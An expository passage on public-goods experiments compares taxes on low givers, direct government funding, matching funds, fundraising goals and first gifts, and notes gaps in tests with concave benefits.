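Taxing those who give less than the others has the best experimental support and requires little information, but only an organiser with the power to tax can use it. A government could also fund the good directly, but it would then need to know the efficient total. A charity has to rely on matches, goals and first gifts. Of these, a goal is the cheapest way to get people to give the last tokens, but donors have to trust the fundraiser not to set it too high.

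Experiments have found that punishment raises giving in the linear game and when returns diminish, including when the benefit is concave. The linear-game finding that punishment works better in long-lasting groups has not been repeated with diminishing returns. Experimenters have tested the tax on low givers in linear games and in games where money kept has diminishing value, but none of the tests described here used a concave benefit. With a concave benefit, the excess giving that Bracht and colleagues observed might disappear sooner, because people would have a reason to give less when their partners gave too much.

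Sponsors' matching funds have been tested even less. *Matching Contributions and the Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* studies them in a game where the group does best by giving everything. Such an experiment can show whether a match raises giving, but not whether people stop when they have given enough.
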